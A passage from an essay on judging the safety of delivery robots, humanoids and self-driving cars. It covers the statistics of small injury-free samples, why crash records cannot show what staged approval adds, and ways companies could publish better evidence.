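An accident rate for delivery robots needs a similar denominator. The collision in Tallinn hurt several people, but a reader can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how far Starship's robots travel and how often they meet buses. A fair comparison would also need an alternative form of delivery, such as a bicycle courier or a van.

A year without injuries in a small fleet of humanoids is weak evidence that a large release would be safe, even if the maker publishes everything. If 100 humanoids each worked 2,000 hours in a year without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries a year, by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000, each working the same hours, would injure 150 people a year. The evidence is even weaker if the first robots worked behind barriers.

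### Why field records can't isolate the approval chain

We can't tell from a crash record, even an excellent one, how much the approval process contributed to it. Nobody has released the same driving software to two similar fleets, one with committee review and one without. A company with good engineers and plenty of money may write better software and also run a better approval process, so its low crash rate could come mostly from the software.

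Comparing Waymo with Cruise doesn't show how much assurance the stages give together. Both companies held permits from the same Californian agencies, so the permits can't explain why one service continued and the other ended. But there are only two companies, and they also differed in software, sensors, management and experience. CrowdStrike offers a slightly closer comparison within one company, because its 2024 outage came from a file that skipped the staged release the company used for its main program. The outage is useful evidence for staging, but it is only one event.

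The chain's successes and errors are also hard to see. Public data include only the software that passed, and no record shows the crashes that a board prevented by rejecting a dangerous release. If the board delays a safe release that would have prevented crashes, those crashes seem to be the old version's fault rather than a result of the delay.

Conditions of approval also make it harder to judge how much assurance the stages give. If a board keeps cars off flooded roads, a low crash rate may be evidence that the restriction works, but not that the software can handle floods. The restriction still protects people, but that benefit may disappear when the company enters a wetter city.

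Companies could produce better evidence without putting anybody at extra risk. Before each release, they could file their predicted crash rates with a regulator, then publish them a year later beside the results. They could also report which stage found each serious fault, how many releases the committee rejected and which faults appeared only in service. For a sample of old releases with known faults, a second committee could review the original documents without being told the outcome. If it missed the same faults as the first committee, the company would have direct evidence that its reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of fault.
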